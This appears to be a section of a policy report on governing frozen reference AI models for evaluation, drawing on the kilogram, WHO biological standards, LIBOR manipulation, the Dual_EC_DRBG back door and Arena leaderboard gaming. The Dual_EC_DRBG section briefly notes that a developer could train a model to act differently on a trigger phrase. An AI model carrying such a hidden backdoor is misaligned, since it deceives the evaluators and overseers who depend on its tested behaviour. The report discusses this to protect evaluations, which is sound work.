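Moonshot AI uses its *K2 Vendor Verifier* to check companies that sell access to its models. The verifier focuses on tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software, such as a search engine. In the November 2025 test, Moonshot's own service made 1,958 calls, and another provider, Fireworks, made 1,703, or 13 per cent fewer. Every call from both was in the correct format, so a check of the format alone would not have distinguished them. The verifier therefore also measures whether each provider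 calls tools in the same situations as Moonshot.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version that adds long mathematics problems because some faults appear only in long answers. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find mistakes before customers do, and plans a permanent public leaderboard. This is a good example for a custodian to follow, except that Moonshot competes with the companies it grades.

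All these methods work best with open weights. With a closed model, an outsider can compare today's answers only with answers saved earlier. The comparison can reveal a change but not its cause, and the outsider can't restore the old version.

### A fixed reference in a moving field

The best way to stop a model from changing is to freeze it, but newer models will surpass it. By November 2026, the best public model had reached 174 on Epoch's index, where GPT-5 is fixed at 150.

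A gap that large makes direct comparison imprecise. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks of difficulty 174, with the same slope as ARC-AGI on Epoch's scale. By Epoch's formula, the new model should solve about 500 of them and GPT-5 about six. Chance alone could easily change GPT-5's count to two or eleven, so the test is a poor measure of how far apart the models are. On easier tasks the new model would get nearly everything right, and its small number of failures would vary by chance in the same way. The custodian can't fix this by checking the old model's weights, because nothing is wrong with them.

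### What it takes to freeze a model

A frozen reference consists of more than its weights.

| Part | How it can change | What the custodian does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, quantisation or a damaged file | Keeps several copies and publishes a hash |
| Text files | A new template, or new rules for splitting text into tokens | Includes them in the hash |
| Software | An update changes a calculation or introduces a fault | Stores the complete working system and doesn't update it |
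| Settings | Someone alters the randomness, maximum length, instructions or filters | Publishes them with every result |
| Hardware | The original chips fail and newer ones round numbers differently | Keeps spares and repeats a set of check questions after any change |

A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single digit anywhere in the file almost certainly produces a different code, so anyone with a copy can confirm in minutes that it matches the official one. But a hash covers only the files and would not have revealed faults like those at Anthropic in 2025, so the custodian also needs the check questions.

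Hardware can affect a model's output because computers round numbers as they calculate. A machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the other 4, so the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but may also add numbers in different orders. If two words are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then change.

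### When a developer withdraws the model

A custodian that uses a closed model can lose access to it altogether. AI as Normal Technology noted that in 2023 OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, which made research that relied on them hard to reproduce.

How much this matters depends on how the custodian used the model. A ranking like AlpacaEval can keep using its baseline model's saved answers. A safety benchmark can use saved answers to test a new evaluator model, but it needs the reference model itself to get answers to new prompts. The 0.99 threshold that Hobbhahn and his co-authors derived from GPT-4o would remain without the model, but regulators could only guess the equivalent threshold on a replacement set of benchmarks from models tested on both sets.

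The simplest protection is to choose a model with open weights. If only a closed model is suitable, the custodian should sign a contract with the developer before making it the reference. The contract could require the developer to deposit the weights and software with a third party, which would release them to the custodian if the developer withdrew the model or went out of business. At a minimum, the contract should require enough notice to test a successor alongside the old model. The custodian should use that time to save the old model's answers to far more questions than the current test contains.

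### The kilogram

The best-known frozen reference was the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a cylinder kept near Paris and made of platinum and iridium, an alloy chosen because it resists corrosion. It had six official copies. NIST's *Kilogram* lists only three rounds of comparison between the prototype and national copies in more than a century (1899–1911, 1939–1953 and 1988–1992), and a special one in 2014 for standards held near Paris.

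Over about a hundred years, most of the official copies gained mass compared with the prototype, by an average of around 50 micrograms, or 50 parts in a billion. Nobody could say whether the copies had become heavier or the prototype lighter. By definition the prototype always weighed exactly one kilogram, so if it lost mass, the mass of everything else in kilograms went up.

*Calibration campaign against the international prototype of the kilogram* (2015) reports that, in the 2014 check, the official copies had moved by an average of only 1 microgram since the previous round, so the old trend had not continued. But the working standards, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) used for everyday calibrations while the prototype stayed in its vault, had all lost mass. The BIPM's working version of the kilogram was off by 35 micrograms.

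In 2019 the world's measurement institutes stopped defining the kilogram by a physical object. They fixed the value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics that is the same everywhere, and defined the kilogram from it. Scientists can measure mass under this definition with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force calculated from the constant. They can also work out the total mass of the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere. NIST explains that before the change, experiments had to be accurate to within 50 parts per billion, at least one of them to within 20, and the two methods had to agree.

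The new definition didn't end the need for comparisons, because the experiments still disagree slightly. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) reports that ten institutes took part in the latest comparison. Until the results agree well enough, laboratories use a shared value based on the average of the last three comparisons. In 2026 that average was 15 micrograms below the old prototype's kilogram, and the previous shared value was 7 below. BIPM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) explains that the committee usually limits a revision to 5 micrograms, so it chose 12 below instead of 15. The committee preferred stability to its best estimate, which is easy to defend when the value's standard uncertainty is 20 micrograms.

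A frozen AI model is better than the prototype in one way, because a hash can show that a copy is identical to the original. But AI has no equivalent of the Planck constant, which lets a laboratory with a Kibble balance produce an accurate kilogram without any copy of the prototype. If every copy of a reference model disappeared, training it again would produce a somewhat different model.

The deeper difficulty is that measured capability and safety depend on which tasks people choose. In the prime-number test, the same version of GPT-4 looked excellent, decent or useless depending on which numbers were tested. Other candidates for a constant have similar problems. Human performance changes as people get better tools. Training compute is a physical quantity, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Pretraining loss is defined precisely, but its value depends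 on the text used to measure it, and any fixed text may eventually appear in the training data.

### Biological standards

Medicine has managed the same problem for decades. Chemists can weigh a simple drug, but the strength of a vaccine or an antibody depends on its effect on living cells, which differs between laboratories. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore sets aside a large batch as an International Standard and assigns it a value. *Availability and use of Standards in vaccine development* describes the units as arbitrarily assigned, much like the points on Epoch's scale. WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* explains that several laboratories test each candidate by a range of methods, an expert committee decides whether to accept it, and custodian laboratories store and distribute it.

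Laboratories use these standards up, so WHO has to replace them. It does so with a bridging study, which tests the old and new standards side by side so that results on one can be converted to the other. A recent example concerns thromboplastin, a substance that makes blood clot. Doctors use it to check whether patients on blood thinners such as warfarin are getting the right dose. Because batches of thromboplastin differ in sensitivity, laboratories convert clotting times to a common scale, the international normalised ratio (INR):

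INR = (patient's clotting time ÷ normal clotting time)^ISI

The international sensitivity index (ISI) is the number that describes a batch. If a patient's blood takes 30 seconds to clot and the normal time is 12 seconds, an ISI of 1.08 gives an INR of 2.7. Most patients should have an INR between 2 and 3.

van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues (2026), in *International collaborative study for the calibration*, describe how they found the ISI of the latest standard. Eight trained people in four laboratories tested fresh blood plasma with the old and new standards on ten different days, using samples from 20 healthy people and 60 patients in each laboratory. They timed the clotting by hand, partly because the standard should last at least 20 years and most automatic instruments don't. Their results ranged from 1.04 to 1.12 and averaged 1.08. WHO accepted the new standard in October 2025.

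One of the study's two warnings for anyone replacing an AI reference is that errors build up. WHO used to keep separate standards made from human and rabbit material, and gave each replacement the average of its results when tested against both. The disagreement between the two kinds and the uncertainty both grew with every replacement. After the previous change, results from one widely used product shifted by 4.3 per cent. WHO now plans to rely on the human standard alone.

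A poor choice of test samples can also make the conversion wrong. Besides fresh plasma, the researchers tried four freeze-dried samples, which are easier to store and ship. These would have put the ISI about 15 per cent too high, at 1.24. The patient in the example would then have had an INR of 3.1 instead of 2.7, and a doctor might have cut the dose for no reason. The freeze-dried samples reacted differently to the two standards, so the conversion they gave was wrong for real patients. In AI, a bridging study that used only small open models might produce a conversion that doesn't work for the large commercial chatbots that most people use.

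In May 2026, WHO replaced its 2004 general rules for setting up these standards with *Recommendations for the preparation, characterization, establishment and use* (2026). A 22-year gap between editions would be too long for AI.

### A medicine that drifted while others copied it

Trastuzumab, sold as Herceptin, is an antibody that treats some breast cancers. Companies developing biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, had to show that their products matched the original, so they bought many batches of Herceptin over several years to measure its properties. Some batches were weaker than earlier ones at getting immune cells to attack tumours, because the sugars attached to the antibody had changed. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* points out that the developers of two biosimilars discovered this change, which routine monitoring of the product had not detected.

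The drift affected clinical trials. One trial compared Amgen's biosimilar with Herceptin by counting the patients who had no detectable tumour left after treatment. The biosimilar did better by 7.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 13.4, according to *The arrival of biosimilar monoclonal antibodies in oncology*. The drugs would count as equivalent only if the whole range was within 13 points either way, so the biosimilar narrowly failed because the range extended too far in its favour. A second analysis of the same trial put the difference at 5.8 points, within the limits. Samsung Bioepis had a similar result with its Herceptin biosimilar. *Influence of pneumatic transportation on the stability of monoclonal antibodies* attributes these results to the change in Herceptin.

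Regulators approved both biosimilars. After three years, 91.9 per cent of patients on Samsung's version had avoided a relapse or other serious event, compared with 85.2 per cent on Herceptin, according to *Systematic Review on the Use of Biosimilars of Trastuzumab*. It is still disputed how much of that gap the weaker batches caused. *Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®* reports similar drift in another breast cancer antibody in 2020 and 2021, and notes that the US regulator recommends testing at least ten batches of a reference medicine.

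A drifting reference can therefore make a product look better or worse than it is, and a single test of the reference won't reveal this. A stable outside standard can help. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* suggests using WHO's standards to detect this kind of drift in medicines. The custodian of a closed reference model could similarly run a frozen open model alongside it in every test. If only the reference's score changed, the reference or its serving software had probably changed. If both scores changed, the custodian should first suspect the test or the evaluator.

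### A replacement procedure for AI

No AI custodian seems to have a full procedure for replacing a reference model. One based on these precedents could have five steps:

1. Freeze the new reference model and publish its hash and settings.
2. Keep both references in force for an overlap period. Three months would be reasonable for a reference that changes once a year.
3. Run both on the same prompts with the same evaluator, and grade a varied group of current systems against each.
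4. Publish the conversion between the two scales, its uncertainty and the data behind it.
5. Retire the old reference on a fixed date, but keep it in working order.

The overlap lets companies see how their grades will change, as industry could when the EPA ran AERMOD and its predecessor on the same 96 hypothetical sources. It also gives them time to amend contracts that name the old reference. Banks faced a huge number of such contracts when the LIBOR interest rate ended.

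If only the reference changes, the conversion is simple. For a scale like AILuminate's:

new ratio = old ratio × (old reference's violation rate ÷ new reference's violation rate)

If the old reference breaks the rules in 3 per cent of answers and the new one in 2 per cent, every ratio rises by half. On 12,000 prompts, that is about 360 and 240 violations, and random variation gives the conversion from old ratios to new ones a standard error of about 8 per cent. Running each model three times would bring that below 5 per cent.

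The conversion becomes less reliable if the custodian changes the prompts or the evaluator at the same time, because different systems may then need different conversions. In this invented example, three systems took both the old test and the new one:

| System | Ratio on the old test | Ratio on the new test | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.8 | × 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.1 | × 1.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 3.4 | × 1.7 |

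The average conversion is about 1.5, which is roughly a tenth too low for C. A custodian should therefore change one thing at a time where possible. Otherwise, it needs many more than three systems and should publish how much the conversions vary as well as their average.

Errors also build up over repeated replacements. If each conversion has an independent error of 5 per cent, some errors will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The usual rule is to square the errors, add them and take the square root. For four replacements:

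total error = √(5² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = √100 = 10%

They don't cancel if every conversion errs in the same direction, perhaps because the evaluator always favours the newer model.

| Replacements | Total error if independent | Total error if all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 22% |
| 9 | 15% | 55% |

A custodian that updated its reference AI model every year would make four replacements in four years, while WHO would take about 80 years if each of its standards lasted 20.

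AI has an advantage here, because running a model doesn't use it up. A custodian that has kept the first reference in working order can compare the fifth one with it directly, which introduces one 5 per cent error instead of four. This works only while one test can measure both models. In the earlier example, GPT-5 solved about six of 1,000 tasks that were hard enough for a model 24 points ahead. On 1,000 tasks halfway between the two in difficulty, GPT-5 should solve about 74 and the newer model about 926, which is enough successes and failures for a useful comparison. With a much wider gap, no single level of difficulty would suit both, and the custodian would have to compare each with a model in between and accept the extra error.

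## How a reference is captured and what protects it

Accidental errors in a reference partly cancel over many updates, but errors that benefit someone tend not to, because a company whose sales depend on a grade has a reason to push every choice of model, every test and every replacement in the same direction. If it succeeds, it has captured the reference, possibly without breaking any rule.

### Four routes

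| Route | Who gains | What the gain looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing which model becomes the reference | A developer whose products compare well with it | A better grade for the same product, or a worse one for a rival |
| Influencing the data or scores | A developer that reports its own figures or sees the test early | A result better than the product deserves |
| Paying or staffing the custodian | Its largest customers, members or funders | Rules that suit them, or privileged access |
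| Delaying or hurrying a change | A company whose grade the change would affect | Extra months of sales under the more favourable reference |

A published selection rule doesn't fully close the first route, because a company can supply the models that the rule selects. Suppose AILuminate's reference score is 3 per cent and a rival's chatbot scores 1.4 per cent, which earns it a grade of "Very Good". The company could publish two small open models that refuse nearly everything and score 1 per cent each. If the rule selected them, the reference score would fall to 1 per cent and the rival's chatbot would drop to "Good", without the company ever contacting MLCommons.

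Delay can be just as valuable. If a "Good" grade earns a company $1 million a month and a new reference would take that grade away, postponing the switch for six months is worth $6 million. Several companies may stand to lose a grade at once, so they share an interest in objecting. The buyers who would benefit from a stricter reference are harder to organise.

### How banks bent LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. A company's loan might charge LIBOR plus two percentage points. Many derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on a price or rate, also used it. According to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024), an estimated $400 trillion of contracts once referred to it.

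The custodian was the British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body. Each working day, banks on a panel submitted the rate at which they thought they could borrow. The calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest.

This removes extreme figures but doesn't stop a bank from shifting the average slightly. Suppose eight banks submit 3.00, 3.02, 3.03, 3.04, 3.05, 3.06, 3.08 and 3.10 per cent. The middle four average 3.045. If the bank at 3.03 submits 3.10 instead, its figure is discarded, but 3.08 moves into the middle four and the average rises to 3.0575. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that increase is worth $312,500.

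The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2012) found that traders at Barclays had asked for such nudges from at least mid-2005, sometimes daily. The employees who submitted the bank's rates often agreed, with replies such as "always happy to help". Barclays' traders also asked other banks to help move Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro.

Barclays had another motive during the financial crisis. A bank that admitted paying a high rate looked as if it was in trouble, so from August 2007 to early 2009 senior managers told the submitters to keep their figures low. The senior dollar submitter warned his supervisor that he would not be "posting honest prices". Separating traders from submitters would have helped with the first problem but not with this one, because senior managers gave the order.

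In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay $200 million to the CFTC, $160 million to the US Justice Department and £59.5 million to the UK regulator. That December, the CFTC alone fined the Swiss bank UBS $700 million. *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), from IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, put total penalties for three banks at more than $2.6 billion by February 2013.

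The criminal cases were less conclusive. English juries convicted two traders, Tom Hayes in 2015 and Carlo Palombo in 2019. Hayes was sentenced to 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025). The court reasoned that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and that a bank could often honestly give any of a range of figures. The trial judge had told Hayes's jury that a figure influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine, but whether it was genuine was for the jury to decide. The court added that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes.

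Opinions are therefore a weak basis for a reference, even when nobody lies. If any rate from 3.02 to 3.06 is defensible, a bank can choose the most profitable one. AI developers have similar freedom when they report their own test results, since they choose the instructions, the number of attempts and the amount of computing. OpenAI's proposal to base shared safety limits partly on pretraining loss would also rely on figures that companies calculate themselves, unless someone else ran the test.

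### The 19 principles

IOSCO responded with 19 principles in four groups. They apply to a benchmark's administrator, which this report calls the custodian.

| Group | What the principles ask for | Possible equivalent for a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (1–5) | One body with overall responsibility, supervision of contractors, conflict rules, internal controls and an oversight function | A named custodian that answers for its evaluators and hosting companies |
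| Quality of the benchmark (6–10) | Sound design, data anchored in real transactions, a ranking of data sources, explanations of results and periodic review | Scores from tests the custodian ran, with any human judgement explained |
| Quality of the method (11–15) | A published method, a procedure for changes, a plan for ending the benchmark, a code for those who submit data and controls over data collection | A published selection rule, notice of each replacement and conditions for developers that supply information |
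| Accountability (16–19) | A complaints procedure, audits, records kept for five years and cooperation with regulators | Appeals, outside checks and stored answers |

Principle 3 also says that nobody who helps determine a benchmark should be paid based on its level. For an AI custodian, that would rule out paying staff a bonus when a major customer gets a good grade.

IOSCO's principles are recommendations. An administrator should publish each year how far it complies and explain any departure. IOSCO expected smaller, less risky benchmarks to need lighter controls. That seems sensible for AI too, because a research leaderboard doesn't need the same controls as a reference with legal force. The principles don't cover official statistics that governments use for public policy, such as inflation figures. By analogy, a reference model kept by a government might be exempt just when political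 pressure was strongest.

There is more evidence that administrators responded to IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks than that the principles prevent manipulation. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of principles for financial benchmarks* (2015) describes a "significant market reaction", but adoption is a poor measure of a rule's effect.

### Replacing LIBOR

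Better governance couldn't save LIBOR, because banks had largely stopped making the loans it was supposed to measure. In 2017, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pointed to the absence of active underlying markets. The committee that managed the move away from LIBOR in the United States also judged, in its closing report (ARRC, 2023), that governance reforms were necessary but could not make up for too few transactions.

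The main successor for dollars is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it from actual overnight loans secured by US government debt. These loans usually exceed $1 trillion a day, so a bank that wanted to move the rate would have to make a huge number of loans at bad prices.

Many contracts that named LIBOR still had years to run. A fallback clause specifies what happens if a contract's reference disappears. In 2020 ISDA, a derivatives trade body, published a protocol that let a firm add such clauses to its existing derivatives contracts with every other firm that signed. Treliant's *LIBOR Reform* reports that many derivatives firms adopted it. Loans and bonds were harder to change because doing so could require the consent of many investors. Congress passed a law for contracts without workable fallbacks, and ABA Banking Journal describes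 the Federal Reserve rule that supplied replacement rates and protected people who used them from lawsuits.

The FCA also required the publication of "synthetic" dollar LIBOR for a while after the banks stopped submitting figures. FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* gives the method:

synthetic LIBOR = forward-looking SOFR + fixed adjustment

The adjustment was necessary because LIBOR had included the risk that a bank might fail, while SOFR is based on loans backed by collateral. For three-month loans, the adjustment was about 0.26 percentage points, the median gap between the two rates over five years. With SOFR at 5.30 per cent, synthetic LIBOR was 5.56 per cent. The FCA called synthetic LIBOR permanently unrepresentative and banned its use in new contracts, but it gave people with old contracts time to change them. The last synthetic rates ended on 30 September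 2024.

According to the New York Fed's *SOFR Transition*, the US move away from LIBOR took billions of dollars and millions of hours of work. The custodian of a reference AI model could avoid a smaller version of this problem by writing the fallback at the start. For example, a government contract might require a "Good" grade against a named version of the reference or, if the custodian retires that version, the equivalent grade under the custodian's published conversion.

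### Dual_EC_DRBG

LIBOR's contributors corrupted the data, whereas an intelligence agency is suspected of corrupting the Dual_EC_DRBG standard itself. The algorithm produces random numbers, which software uses to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to work out the keys and read the messages.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together to give other points on it. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times. This is easy to do, but for large numbers it is practically impossible to undo. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and at each step calculates:

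output = horizontal coordinate of *s* × *Q*

next secret = horizontal coordinate of *s* × *P*

Someone who sees the output can find *s* × *Q* but not *s*. But suppose the person who chose the points made *P* equal to *d* × *Q* and kept *d*. That person could calculate:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

This gives the next secret, and with it every later output. The actual algorithm discards 16 bits of each output, which leaves about 65,000 possibilities that a computer can easily try.

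The points came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which did not publicly explain how it had chosen them. NIST adopted the algorithm in 2006 despite warnings about its security. The next year, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that a number like *d* could exist. NIST kept the algorithm for six more years. In September 2013, journalists reported, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had put a back door in it. Nobody has published *d*, so the back door remains unproven, though very strongly suspected.

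According to Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm in autumn 2013, published a draft of a new standards process in February 2014 and asked its main advisory committee for a review. The committee set up an expert panel, and its conclusions appeared that July in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that the experts found NIST had lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and had trusted the NSA too much. According to Threatpost, they recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and define its relationship with the NSA more clearly. NIST couldn't break off contact, because it is legally required to consult agencies such as the NSA on security standards. The committee wanted NIST to be able to assess the NSA's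 advice and reject it.

NIST removed the algorithm from its standard and adopted a final version of the new process in 2016, with commitments to openness and a balance of interests. It also ran a public competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. In 2022 two outside researchers broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. They did so before NIST had adopted SIKE, which is good evidence for open review. It is less clear that the new process would stop a patient intelligence agency that knows things outsiders don't.

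An AI custodian could become equally dependent on developers, who usually know far more about their models than any government tester. Publishing the reference model's weights would help but wouldn't be enough, because a developer can train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and inspecting billions of weights is an unreliable way to find that. A hash would show only that everyone had the same file, even if that file was compromised.

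### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-documented AI case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It has no official reference model, but its rankings influence investment and publicity, so developers have reasons to skew the rankings in their favor, as they would with a reference model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers.

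Some developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the ranking for image tasks. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because chance affects each score. If the errors follow a bell curve:

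expected best score = true score + *k* × standard deviation of the errors

The multiplier *k* depends on the number of versions. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect is:

| Identical versions tested | *k* | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

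Access to data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes and prompts, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 per cent of the contests, compared with 3.3 per cent for a model from Reka, a small company. Arena had also quietly stopped using 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

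To see whether Arena data helped, the researchers trained models on different amounts of it. Increasing its share of the training mix from zero to 70 per cent raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Other tasks benefited little.

Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It said larger companies tested more models because they made more. It also objected to counting open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, and put their combined share at 40.9 per cent. It pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so gains there may not carry over to human votes.

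The sharpest disagreement was about how much private testing inflates a score. The paper's simulation produced a gain of about 100 points from ten versions according to one passage, and 50 points from 20 versions according to another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in.

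Arena is probably right that the simulation overstates the part due to chance. By the formula above, Arena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for a model with thousands of votes. Arena is also right that the two identical Aya copies scored within each other's margins of error, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer allowed to choose would publish the higher score.

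New votes also can't remove a real difference between versions, even when one version is only better at pleasing voters. Meta did not publicly release the version of Llama 4 Maverick that first ranked near the top of Arena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised that model for human preference. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at around 32nd place.

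Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their interpretation, but the counts of private and retired models don't depend on that interpretation.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Readers can compare the April 2026 edition of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* with the paper's five recommendations.

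| Recommendation | Arena's rule a year later |
|---|---|
| Publish every score and allow no withdrawals | Developers can still withdraw unreleased models and receive the results privately |
| Limit private versions, perhaps to three at once | No fixed limit, subject to capacity |
| Retire the same share of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Choose contests to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Mostly equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models |
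| Disclose which models are retired | A public list |

Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It originally planned to do so only if the developer had tested more than ten models at once. A developer can't stop tests of a public model once they begin. A developer that gives Arena early access before a public launch must confirm in writing that the early and public versions are identical. Arena has also kept a public log of changes to its method since July 2025 and published its ranking software. These are improvements, but Arena's rules still let developers choose among private results.

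### Who pays for the tests

Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million a year by June 2026. In October, Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million funding round for Arena (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI. No public evidence shows that customers or investors have influenced a score. Still, Arena earns its money from the firms it ranks, so offending the largest of them would be costly.

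*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also run private tests of their models. Scale AI is its main example. These companies have a commercial conflict of interest, and the same experts may also help write the training data and judge the results, which would favour models trained to suit their taste. In June 2025, a few months after the paper appeared, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale.

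A dispute arose over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, because OpenAI had paid for the problems and had early access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about the funding. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also kept a separate set whose answers OpenAI couldn't see.

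When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 per cent of the problems. The December result came from a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders couldn't rule it out. The test might not have existed without OpenAI's money, so a ban on company funding could leave fewer tests. Disclosing the funding before anyone wrote a problem would have had almost no downside.

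### Political pressure

A public custodian depends less on companies but is more exposed to pressure from governments. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means developers should not build partisan judgements into a model's answers, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. A company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay the cost of replacing its model.

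Supporters argue that the government, as a customer, may refuse to pay for a product that distorts facts. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. It applies to federal purchases and does not govern what companies sell to anyone else. The budget office's guidance of December 2025 relies largely on supplier documents and ways for users to report bad answers, which is milder than a government test of every opinion.

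Critics reply that a government is not asking for neutrality when it singles out one side's ideas as ideology. Large developers also tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so a federal condition could affect private users. It is reasonable to require a model to be accurate about a pope's race, but no similar fact settles what a neutral answer on immigration or abortion would be.

A reference model wouldn't settle which chatbot is neutral, because someone would still choose the test questions. Suppose chatbot A gives slanted answers to 10 per cent of questions on immigration and 4 per cent on climate, while B does the reverse. If 70 per cent of the test is about immigration and the rest is about climate, A's answers are slanted 8.2 per cent of the time and B's 5.8 per cent. If 70 per cent is about climate, the scores swap. An official could therefore make either chatbot the neutral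 reference by changing the mix of questions.

Governments can also change what a custodian looks for. When the UK renamed its AI institute, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It argued that a small team should concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is a defensible priority, but people harmed by a biased hiring system might reasonably want a public body to test for bias. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the renaming of CAISI as an end to censorship and regulation under the guise of national security. In its AI Action Plan, the administration then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks, and told CAISI to examine Chinese models for Communist Party views.

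An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its agencies, and a custodian that no politician could influence would be hard to hold to account. The greater danger is that the test's purpose changes while its grades appear unchanged. If a new minister drops bias from the test, the grade "Good" should not keep the same name and version number.

### Defences and the evidence for them

| Defence | Route it mainly closes | Evidence |
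|---|---|---|
| Observable inputs | False or selective scores | Good, though real data can also be manipulated |
| Separated funding | Pressure through money | Good, from a field experiment outside AI |
| Conflict rules | Pressure through money and staff | Widely adopted, with little proof of effect |
| Public change logs | Quiet changes to the model or rules | Some, if the custodian has to answer objections |
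| Outside audit | Hidden faults in any of the four | Good at finding problems, often late |
| Appeals | Wrong individual results | Thin |
| A planned successor | Delay by those who benefit from the old reference | Good, from the end of LIBOR |

To use observable inputs, the custodian would run the tests itself and store every answer. Where companies make the comparisons themselves, as under the EU's Code of Practice, they would keep the full results of every attempt. The foreign exchange market shows the limits of this defence. A widely used daily rate was based on trades in a one-minute window, but traders at several banks shared their customers' orders and traded in ways that moved the rate. In November 2014 regulators fined six banks about $4.3 billion. Using real trades makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Similarly, an AI developer that trains on a test can produce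 genuine answers that still mislead.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the evidence for separated funding, from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show that the central fund alone would have worked. An AI custodian could copy the whole arrangement by charging every developer a standard fee and choosing the laboratory for them.

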